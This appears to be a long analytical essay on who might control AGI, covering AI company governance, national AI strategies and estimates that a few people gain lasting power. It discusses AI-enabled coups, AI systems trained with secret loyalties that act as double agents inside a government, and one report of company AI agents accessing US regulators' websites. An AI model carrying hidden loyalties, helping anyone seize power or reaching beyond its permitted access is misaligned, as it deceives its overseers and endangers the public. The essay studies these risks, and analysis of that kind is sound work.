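This argument has some merit. An organisation without advanced AI has none to share, and a company that fell far behind would have little influence over how others used theirs. Having several leading companies would also make it harder for any one of them to dominate. The argument is weaker if one company gets far ahead, because it would then have to give up an advantage that nobody could take from it. Its promises would matter most then, but it would also face the least risk in breaking them.

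The most reliable way to distribute an AI model widely is to publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and the company cannot take it back. OpenAI released two such models in 2025 but kept its most powerful ones closed. Anthropic had released none by August 2026 and had declined in July to endorse the practice, according to SiliconANGLE. Both companies can defend withholding weights on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a published model that turns out to help people make weapons. Because the companies' best models are closed, people can use them only as long as the companies allow it.

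### Which promises anyone could enforce

In *Our principles*, Altman does not name anyone who could hold OpenAI to its principles. He reserves the right to change them as the company learns more, and promises to be transparent about when, how and why. He can imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". A dangerous new capability could justify restricting access for a while, but a company that wanted to keep AGI for itself could give the same reason.

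Some of the promises have also become less definite since 2018. Euronews (2026) compares the new principles with the old Charter, in which OpenAI said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The new principles leave out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a like-minded project close to AGI. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious problems before it goes further. He also wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, but does not say which decisions, or what would happen if a vote went against the company.

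OpenAI took on firmer obligations when it restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the new structure on conditions, including that OpenAI's nonprofit keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general can act if OpenAI breaks these conditions, so the conditions are more useful than any statement of principles. But they mostly protect safety and the charitable mission. They do not limit how much power OpenAI may acquire, and a company could pursue supremacy while believing that this served its mission.

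Anthropic's main internal check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its purpose. The Trust can choose a majority of the directors, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Amodei calls for mechanisms that go further, and thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies. He writes that AI cannot safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

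Amodei's proposed regulator could block a model for any of four dangers, none of which is the use of AI to seize power. It would therefore have no grounds to stop a safe and obedient model that helped its maker dominate everyone else. But giving the regulator authority to block such a model would let the government decide which companies had too much power, and Amodei thinks governments are more dangerous than companies.

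In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei suggests some commitments that outsiders could check more easily. Companies might promise not to build or stockpile military hardware privately, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. An auditor with access to a company's records could see who had used its computers and for how long. Amodei offers these as ideas for the industry and does not commit Anthropic to them in the essay.

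Anthropic has also tried to build a restraint into the AI itself. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and conduct it wants the model to have. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is close to Ball's. Seizing power used to require the cooperation of many people, and AI could replace them, so Claude should think of itself as one of the many hands that can refuse. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and those involved are acting openly.

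If the training worked, this would be a more direct obstacle to a coup than any promise by a chief executive, because the plotters' own tools would resist them. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so its leaders could change either. Anthropic also acknowledges training some specialised models to which the constitution does not fully apply, and a plotter inside the company would presumably want to use one of those. The restraint therefore mainly protects the public from Anthropic's customers. It protects the public from Anthropic itself only if outsiders can inspect every powerful model the company runs.

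Ball's essay opens with a quotation from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" could hold back people determined to gain power. Most of the companies' commitments are barriers of this kind. Courts, state officials and independent directors can enforce a few, but these deal with safety, corporate purpose and charitable assets, and only indirectly with who will control AGI.

None of the speakers below claims a right to rule, so critics who call their warnings a bid for power have to infer that motive from what the companies do. But in the table, Altman and Amodei both give their own companies a leading part in preventing the outcome they fear.

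| Speaker | Date | Whose control the speaker fears | Role the speaker claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace" | October 2024 | Autocracies' | Advocate of a lead for democracies |
| Altman, *Three Observations* | February 2025 | Authoritarian governments' | Provider of AI that gives individuals more control |
| Thiel, San Francisco lectures | September and October 2025 | A world state's, justified by fear of catastrophe | Critic of those who spread the fear |
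| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | January 2026 | The Chinese Communist Party's, then democracies', other states' and AI companies' | Supplier of AI to democracies, under public scrutiny |
| Altman, "ring of power" post | April 2026 | Anyone's who wants to be "the one to control AGI" | Someone who would share the technology |
| Altman, *Our principles* | April 2026 | A few companies' | Provider of AGI to as many people as possible |
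| Altman and Pachocki | June 2026 | A few companies', governments' or individuals' | Builders of an automated researcher and of a personal AGI for everyone |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | June 2026 | Governments' and companies', and above all autocracies' | Head of a company that asks for binding regulation |
| Ball | August 2026 | A state's that no longer needs its people, or a dominant company's | Researcher on the balance of power, inside OpenAI |
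| Altman, Senra interview | August 2026 | A few companies' or people's, helped by fear of AI | Defender of the public's say over the future |

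## Governments: leadership, dominance and fear of a rival's order

A government that wanted to run a singleton would start from a much stronger position than Musk or Altman, because it can raise an army, seize a data centre or cut off another country's supply of chips. Politicians also promise to lead, win or dominate in AI more freely than most company founders do, though some mean only that their country's companies should sell more software.

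### Four aims that sound alike

Official talk about AI tends to mix four aims, which would give a state very different powers over others.

| Aim | What the state could do to others | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Technological leadership: having the best AI | Set technical standards, charge high prices, refuse to sell | Copy the technology, buy elsewhere or go without |
| Military superiority: being able to defeat other countries' forces | Win wars and threaten to start them | Deter an attack with nuclear weapons, or resist an occupation |
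| Hegemony: leading an order that most states go along with | Write most of the rules and punish those who leave | Keep their own governments, and leave at a price |
| Singleton | Stop any challenge, and settle matters such as taxes and borders everywhere | Only what the state allows |

Achieving one of these aims does not automatically bring the next. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, discussed how America could lead in frontier AI and still lose a war if its armed forces failed to use the best models. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why people who predict this pay so little attention to factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics.

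A country can gain hegemony without conquest. The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argue in an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that the United States and China are building AI "empires" (Chinese version in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文*, 2026). The two countries control the best models and the chips and capital behind them, so every other country that wants advanced AI comes to depend on one of them.

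They also think that such empires are expensive to keep, and that empires exhaust themselves more often than they fall to invaders. A great power may manage two of technological leadership, commitments around the world and generous welfare at home, but will struggle to manage all three. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. AGI might remove this limit if it made the leader's economy grow fast enough, but the leader would have to pay for AGI first.

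After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States had the best technology, the strongest armed forces and, by most accounts, hegemony. It still could not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006, or China from growing into a rival. A state can therefore achieve all three of these aims and still be far from a singleton.

Neither "singleton" nor "lock-in" appears in the two American documents discussed below, a commission's recommendation of an AGI programme and the introduction to the Trump administration's AI plan. This proves little about what officials want, since a government could seek permanent supremacy without knowing these philosophical terms. Readers have to judge those aims from the powers officials ask for and how they say they would use them.

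### Putin's lesson for schoolchildren

On 1 September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students in a televised lesson that AI brought enormous opportunities and threats that were hard to foresee, and that whoever led in it would become the ruler of the world. More than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch, according to Gant News.

The Associated Press' *Putin* (2017), a news report from the same day, says that Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how. Gant News quotes him as saying that Russia would do so if it became the leader in AI, just as it already shared atomic and nuclear technology.

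Putin's prediction is close to the first premise of the argument for seeking control, that one party could come to run the world through AI. He warns against a monopoly, but when he promises to share the technology, he imagines Russia in the lead. This hints at control as a goal, though in a generous form.

Given the nuclear comparison, the promise is less generous than it sounds. Russia builds nuclear power stations abroad but does not give other countries nuclear weapons, and its customers often rely on it for fuel and maintenance for decades. A country that shared AI on the same terms would keep the most dangerous systems for itself and gain influence over everyone who used the rest, which would be a route to hegemony.

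Putin's dislike of monopoly is weak evidence of what Russia would do if it were winning. Russia was well behind the United States and China, and a country with little chance of a monopoly has an obvious reason to oppose one. Putin was also encouraging children to study science, not announcing a programme to build AGI. It seems fairest to class the speech as an expression of ordinary rivalry that included a warning.

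However, anyone who hears only Putin's line about ruling the world may take it as a statement of Russian ambition. Someone who follows Hanson's advice about talk of total war would give equal weight to Putin's prediction and his offer to share, but not much to either.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

American officials have been more specific. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, voted for the report. The report also recommends that the government offer long contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give the project national priority for supplies.

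The commissioners define AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most writers would call superintelligence. Yet the recommendation does not mention alignment or explain what the United States would do with such a system. The commissioners evidently took for granted the second premise, that whoever builds AGI can direct it.

Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners argue that the country that leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour and enjoy the economic benefits far into this century. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of Palantir, defended the recommendation by observing that countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. This is an argument for leadership, military superiority and perhaps hegemony, but not for a singleton, because other powers would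 remain.

The order the commissioners fear is also not quite a Chinese singleton. They believe China wants to replace the United States as the leading power, but they accuse it of pursuing "multipolarization", a dangerous form of pluralism in which America and its allies are weaker and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can freely threaten their neighbours. Unlike the preventive founder in the earlier illustration, the commissioners seem to prefer American leadership even to a world of several equal powers, so their motive is partly preventive and partly a wish to keep America in the lead.

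The commissioners' evidence that China was racing to AGI is weak. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called it "threadbare". The commissioners' executive summary describes Chinese work on uncrewed vehicles, data processing and military decision-making, and notes that the United States leads in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. None of this shows that China's government had decided to build AGI, let alone to use it to rule the world. In the terms of the illustration, the commissioners recommended seeking control but gave little reason to think that *q*, the chance that a rival would seek it, was high.

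A few months later, Axios (2025) reported that both parties were keen to outcompete China, and that neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned to regulate AI much. These conditions would make an AGI race more dangerous, because the government would be pushing companies to move faster while doing little to make them careful.

### "Unchallenged" dominance

Three days after his inauguration in January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes the order's aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with Trump's statement that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

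The officials who signed the introduction describe a more familiar goal than a singleton, although this language sounds like Bostrom's definition of one. They write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. (The government's *AI Action Plan* web page now has "security" in place of "military".) They want American chips, models and applications to become the world's standard, and they want allies to build on them. When the White House (2025) announced the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of ensuring that the world "continues to run on American technology".

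The plan goes beyond leadership towards hegemony, because a country would gain a great deal of leverage if the world ran on its technology. But the officials compare the contest to the space race, which suggests that they do not expect the winner in AI to rule the world. The Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower for 22 years after the United States landed people on the Moon in 1969.

Their policy on open models also fits poorly with a plan for sole control. They want the government to encourage American companies to publish the weights of their models, which they consider strategically valuable because such models could become global standards. Publishing weights can spread American influence, but a government that hoped to be the only one with powerful AI would be unlikely to recommend it.

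The administration also wants open models "founded on American values", and tells a government centre to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Officials clearly expect AI to carry values across borders. This is still far from value lock-in, because users can modify open models and a later president can change the policy.

In a less noticed recommendation, the White House asks intelligence agencies and other departments to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects that may affect national security. This could make a race less likely. Finding out whether China is really trying to build superintelligence could save both countries from another false alarm like the missile gap. The same intelligence could also help American officials identify what to sabotage.

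The plan mostly describes ordinary rivalry in grand language. That language may still do some harm, because a Chinese official who reads that America seeks "unchallenged" dominance has little reason to assume this refers to market share.

### Who would direct an American AGI

None of these documents settles who in the United States would control AGI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal observes that private laboratories increasingly rival states in power. These companies have the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge about their strengths and weaknesses. Segal urges officials to work closely with them, and warns that politicising the relationship would slow innovation and make other countries trust American technology less.

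In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth clashed openly with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and proposed treating the company as a risk to the government's supply chain. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor had expected officials to attempt something like nationalising AI, but not so soon. After looking more closely, the blogger decided that the dispute did not much resemble nationalisation and that Hegseth's proposed order was much broader than he could plausibly enforce.

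The dispute was about the US government's power over an American company, and it did not show that Hegseth wanted a singleton. But a government that wants to use AGI against a foreign rival first needs to control the AGI, and a company that can refuse some military uses limits that control. Citizens might have good reason to want companies to keep the ability to refuse. Segal says superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power, but adds that this is not guaranteed.

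### China's objection to monopoly

China's government prefers to speak of equality. Its 2017 AI plan did seek technological leadership, aiming to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and it opposed technological monopolies, unilateral coercion and exclusive groups that keep others from developing AI. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

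Read literally, these texts reject both hegemony and a singleton. They also suit China's position, because the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, and a rule against coercion and exclusive groups would have helped China catch up. As with Putin's remark about monopoly, a country would make this objection whether it opposed all dominance or only dominance by others.

American officials see a different policy in practice. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that China wants global dominance in sectors including AI, chips and robotics, and uses subsidies to make every other country more dependent on its goods. China can sincerely oppose American monopolies while building its own. The Chinese editors who introduced the essay by Ferguson and his co-authors on Huxiu found it useful, but objected that calling China an empire reflects Western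 ideological bias.

Since 2023, China's government has also required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The rule applies inside China, and the government can revise it. But if AGI took over policing and the army, a similar rule could help preserve one party's doctrine against its own successors as well as its critics. The official texts on global governance would not prevent this, because they affirm each country's right to its own social system.

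These statements show ordinary rivalry and a warning about American dominance. They contain no sign that a government aims to create a singleton or lock in its values, but a government with that goal would be unlikely to publish it.

### "The free world must prevail"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a race more openly than any of these governments. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he argues that those with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it. He reasons that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a country a year or two behind would be fighting with obsolete weapons.

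His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He thinks superintelligence would probably let the side with the lead destroy even a nuclear arsenal, by locating submarines with better sensors, sending in swarms of tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If AI improved quickly enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

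The Gulf War supports Aschenbrenner's claim about battles better than his claim about dominance. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. American forces overthrew him in 2003, then spent years fighting insurgents. Aschenbrenner could answer that robots would make an occupation easier, but that adds an assumption. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and James Fearon's objection about untested disarming strikes applies to countries that have them.

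Aschenbrenner is one of the few writers on national strategy who mentions value lock-in by name. He fears that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer face coups or rebellions, and that the Chinese Communist Party could enforce its version of the truth completely. He supports democracy because he does not know which values are right, and wants people to keep finding and correcting their mistakes through experiment and competition. He denies that he merely thinks "our values are better".

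Aschenbrenner's argument fits the preventive reading almost exactly. He even shares MacAskill's reason for opposing lock-in, yet he concludes that the United States must win.

He considers a safety treaty fanciful. The arms-control agreements of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a lead of months in superintelligence were decisive, a country that cheated could gain everything. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years and spend some of it on safety. If the lead were only two months, he expects that America would race ahead without any caution. By late 2026, the best Chinese models were only some months behind, which is much closer to the two-month case he feared.

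Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on dangerous technology, and American military power would ultimately enforce them.

Such an arrangement could well be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. If the United States could defeat any army, disable any nuclear arsenal and stop anyone else from building superintelligence, it could prevent every threat to its supremacy. It could probably also impose taxes or move borders, and it would keep that ability even if it promised not to use it. Aschenbrenner wants to save pluralism, but in the order he describes, other powers would be independent only as long as Washington kept its word. He admits that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard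 to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush dissent and impose a grand plan, and he can only hope that Americans would follow the wisdom of their country's founders.

The deal would also only partly address his worst fear. If the United States did not interfere in China, the Communist Party could continue to rule there, and it might rule for much longer if the shared benefits included advanced robots and surveillance. To withhold anything that could be used for repression, Washington would have to decide which parts of Chinese life to supervise, which would look a lot like interference.

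China would have to accept the deal just as it was about to lose the power to enforce it. Suppose a Chinese leader values a balance of power at 80, life under a deal that America keeps at 60, and complete defeat at −100. Sabotaging the American project would restore the balance if it worked and bring defeat if it failed. With a 30 per cent chance of success, sabotage is worth −46, so the leader should accept the deal if America seems at least 34 per cent likely to keep it. With a 60 per cent chance, sabotage is worth 8, and the leader would need about 68 per cent confidence. The numbers are invented, but they show why Aschenbrenner's offer works only with well-defended data centres or considerable trust. He himself expects a strong incentive to attack the leading country's computers before that country pulls irreversibly ahead.

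### "The Bitter Struggle"

Buchanan returned to the subject in *The Bitter Struggle* (Buchanan and Collins, 2026), which went on sale on 10 November. His co-author, Tantum Collins, had also worked at the White House, as director for technology and national security. According to the publisher's description, the book makes an urgent case that democracies must achieve pre-eminence in AI. Buchanan and Collins argue that whoever controls AI that can outperform people at almost every mental task will have unprecedented power, and that the United States and its allies must not lose the contest.

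Their aim resembles Amodei's coalition of democracies, but they put more weight on government. They had already warned, in an essay discussed in Foreign Affairs' *The Limits of the American Way of AI*, that the American way of developing AI was reaching its limits, which could erode or even end US dominance. In the book they add that democracies are failing to use AI even where they invented it.

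They also think that how democracies win may matter most. The struggle in the title takes place largely inside democracies, which have to choose between security and liberty, speed and caution, and power and principle. This warning is more useful than a general preference for democracy, because an elected government that used AGI to watch its citizens and replace its soldiers might defeat its foreign rivals but lose the institutions that made victory worthwhile.

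Bayesian Investor quotes the book's ending, in which Buchanan and Collins write that if democracies fail to attain "preeminence over autocracies", use AI wisely or preserve their values, it will be because they "lacked the nerve". The reviewer could not find a good explanation for this emphasis on nerve, which fits poorly with the rest of the book's argument. A government may need nerve to restrict chip exports or build data centres, but it would also need nerve to hold back a profitable or powerful system, and hurried readers will probably remember only the first kind.

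Seeking pre-eminence over autocracies means seeking military superiority and hegemony to prevent rivals from imposing their own order. This does not have to mean a singleton, since several democracies could share the lead and restrain one another. They could also preserve their values in a new era without locking them in, as long as voters can still change those values later.

### How much of a lead is enough

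Someone who wants only to prevent a rival's order should, in principle, be satisfied with enough power to resist it. Bauschard takes this position. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He wants democracies to keep enough technological, economic and military strength to deter aggression, but does not accept that this requires an overwhelming advantage. He asks how China would react if America got one, and why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of strength irrelevant.

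Aschenbrenner would answer the first point by saying that parity can't last. If small leads grow quickly into complete dominance, a country that aims only to keep up is betting that it will never fall a few months behind. On a smooth version of Yudkowsky's landscape, Bauschard's defensive policy would work, and pursuing dominance would frighten rivals for no gain. On a steep one or one with cliffs, deterrence could collapse suddenly, and a preventive government would be tempted to seek supremacy.

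Governments do not know whether a lead of a few months would be decisive, and a mistake in either direction would be serious. If Aschenbrenner is right that it would be, his own remedy also becomes more dangerous, because China would have very little time to judge American intentions and American engineers would face the shortage of time that Katzke and Futerman described. Bauschard's policy at least lets governments build up defences while officials learn more.

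### Calls for shared limits

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction.

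Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI".

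Both leaders gave warnings and proposed joint action. Neither asked for control of AGI, so their statements fit neither the goal reading nor the preventive reading. Britain would gain some prestige from a successful compact, and the UN would gain a larger role, but wanting these things is an ordinary political motive.

Disclosure and independent checks could provide the verified restraint that preventive governments need. Ferguson and his co-authors also see arms control as a way to ease the rivalry. According to Huxiu, they suggest restricting models that could carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, and setting release thresholds, though they expect supervision to be difficult.

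Opponents may reply that global oversight is a step towards a singleton, as Thiel feared. The journalist Robert Wright, in a conversation published by Lawfare, distinguishes "global governance" from "world government". States can agree on inspections and limits while keeping their armies, taxes and borders. Such a framework would lack the powers in Bostrom's definition, and any state strong enough could leave it. These limits protect pluralism, but they would also make the framework weakest against the country most likely to dominate the rest.

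Burnham's central principle, that AI should remain under human control, has a different gap. It guards against a misaligned AI taking over, but a dictator who personally directed an obedient AGI would satisfy it, as would a small group of officials with an army of loyal robots. China's 2023 initiative likewise asks that AI always remain under human control, which is what a would-be controller wants. To guard against a singleton with a human ruler, governments would also have to agree on how much computing power one party may command, who may inspect its systems and who can stop it from using them, and the United States and China would have to give up the most.

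## How likely it is that a few people gain lasting control

The argument for seeking control of AGI begins with the premise that one agent could come to run world affairs through it. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates the chance of a similar outcome, in which fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, at about 23 per cent. The essay appeared on LessWrong on 26 November and also in Forethought's newsletter.

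That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment. Without these assumptions the chance is probably lower, because no small group can direct an AI that nobody controls. Suppose superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, people have a 60 per cent chance of solving alignment. The risk would then be about 11 per cent, leaving aside any other way for so few people to gain control. I invented both percentages, but alignment is clearly unsolved in today's systems. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the US capital markets regulator.

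Control by fewer than 25 people is also not quite the same as a singleton. Three heads of state who divided the world between them would count towards the 23 per cent even though no single agency stood above them, while a democratic world republic would be a singleton but would not count. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adds the condition that the disempowerment of everyone else must become structurally entrenched, which would exclude a junta that fell after five years.

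### Where the 23 per cent comes from

To reach these figures, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a large question into smaller ones can expose an assumption that a single guess would hide, but it adds no new evidence, and small changes in the inputs can change the result a lot. Suppose a route to power has four steps, all of which must succeed. If each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the route has about a 6 per cent chance. If each has a 70 per cent chance, which hardly anyone could show to be a better or worse guess, the route has a 24 per cent chance.

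The author therefore gives wide ranges, and other people's estimates vary even more. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, gives a more than 50 per cent chance that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default. Its author also ran a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027, but expects the post to be wrong in specific ways. In 2008, Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a lasting totalitarian world government within a thousand years. These estimates are for different events, so averaging them would be meaningless.

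The ranking of the routes is more reliable than the estimate of their total probability. The ranking depends largely on who already commands armies, police and courts, which is much easier to determine than when superintelligence will arrive.

### Heads of government and company founders

Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company.

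An autocrat would not need a coup at home, because few people there can overrule him. His country would have to overtake the democracies in AI and then turn its lead into power over them. Overtaking them looks possible but far from certain. The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026, and a country that is behind when AI starts to accelerate its own development may fall further back. Even with a lead, the autocrat would face the nuclear weapons of the United States, Britain and France.

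A president would start with less control at home but perhaps with better AI. He could ally with the head of the leading AI company, using his power to command the armed forces and hold back regulators while the company supplied AI to do work that soldiers and officials might refuse. The company would then no longer have to worry about the part of its government that the president controlled.

Recent American policy makes such an alliance a little easier to imagine. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. According to Görgen, it recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. This shows a shared preference for light regulation, which is far from a plot. But if companies audit themselves, fewer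 outsiders will see the records that might reveal one.

An elected leader also has limited time in office, whereas a founder may run a company for decades. If superintelligence were equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years, a president with four years left would have a 20 per cent chance of being in office when it came.

nonplus estimates that routes through a company leader add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can notice that the company is gaining power and stop it.

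80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. To produce as much as everyone else combined, a country with a quarter of world output would have to triple it while the rest of the world's output stayed the same. A company with 1 per cent would have to multiply its output 99 times. If AGI doubled their output every year, the country would need about 19 months. The company would need more than six and a half years, which would give a government plenty of time to notice. Output is only a rough guide to power, though, since a company might invent a decisive weapon while it was still small.

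### Whether one company could pull away

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how a company might overpower its own government. Cotra expects that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's system were vastly better than all others, only that same system could provide adequate protection against it, so the police and the armed forces would depend on the company. If the company had trained the system to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

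Nobody had that kind of lead in 2025 or 2026. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. In November, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general ability and trailed it by three points on another. But such indices compare released models, and a company could be further ahead with a model it uses only internally.

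A short lead in time could also become a large lead in ability. Suppose one company is three months ahead, and AI systems improve tenfold each year by some measure. The leader's system then scores about 1.8 times as high as its rival's. If automated research makes progress ten times as fast and the rival is still three months behind, the leader's system scores more than 300 times as high. The rival might catch up by copying or stealing methods, and the leader might run out of computing power for experiments. But the closeness of the race in 2026 is not a good reason to expect it to stay close. Mowshowitz thinks AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, and also that it might not.

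Keeping several companies evenly matched would prevent any one of them from dominating, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time to make each system safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to change that training secretly, and a third party would check compliance.

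One of her readers, Linch, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company takeover. The president and his officials might then control the goals of the best AI systems and when companies may release them. A founder who expected AGI to make him powerful could end up building it for somebody else, as Oppenheimer did with the bomb.

A company that did win would have few internal checks on its leader. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a privately developed AGI will by default answer either to the chief executive or to the company's governing bodies. If it answered to the chief executive, that person would probably be a dictator in practice. If it answered to the governing bodies, the chief executive might still outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once AGI had made it powerless. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would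 in effect govern the world. A company is less likely to win than a democratic government, but the result would probably be worse, so the 8 per cent still matters.

### What would help or hinder a small group

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify some conditions that would help either kind of contender. One is AI loyal to whoever heads an institution, which would be most useful to a head of state.

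Another route to control is to train a secret loyalty into an AI system that appears to serve its users faithfully. This would suit a company leader best, since a government might install the system in its own forces without noticing anything wrong. The main argument for giving company leaders poor odds assumes that the government can see the danger coming, so a secret loyalty weakens that argument.

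The paper also raises a concern about exclusive access. A few people might be able to use AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons before others know it exists.

They recommend that developers and governments forbid AI systems to help with coups, and that military systems obey the law instead of one person. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with models. They also want several separate groups to have access to the most capable systems, so that no faction has them to itself. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, mentions that Hadshar favours the similar idea of ensuring that several branches of government have the best AI.

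Most of these measures would be less effective against an alliance between a president and an AI company, because the president would appoint many of the officials who enforce them. Legislatures and courts would then need their own access to advanced AI and their own experts.

A small group might gain lasting control without a coup. The 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar includes a scenario in which AI makes people rich and they vote for whichever candidate offers them the most. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes. Elections continue, and there is no coup for soldiers to refuse to join. The oligarchs would also be able to deny what they were doing more easily, perhaps even to themselves.

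### Reasons to doubt that anyone would succeed

No earlier invention gave its first user control of the whole world. Britain industrialised first, and its empire covered about a quarter of the world's land at its height, but by 1900 the United States and Germany each made more steel than Britain. British laws against exporting machinery and against the emigration of skilled workers failed to stop the knowledge from spreading. Samuel Slater, who had learned his trade in an English cotton mill, memorised the designs, emigrated in 1789 and helped start the American textile industry.

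AGI might break this pattern by doing the research that keeps its owner ahead, and the precedents are too few to rule that out. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened as 1 in (*n* + 2) after *n* failures. If 20 major technologies have failed to produce a world ruler, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance. The choice of 20 is arbitrary, and the rule ignores everything that makes AI different, but even this crude estimate is high enough to worry about.

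Other states could also fight back. A November 2026 podcast from Forethought discusses how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. The country might use this unusually large lead to put missile interceptors in orbit and lock its rivals out of space, but the rivals could still respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. One of the guests, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. The lead would also be unlikely to make SpaceX's founder a world ruler, because the company needs government licences to launch its rockets.

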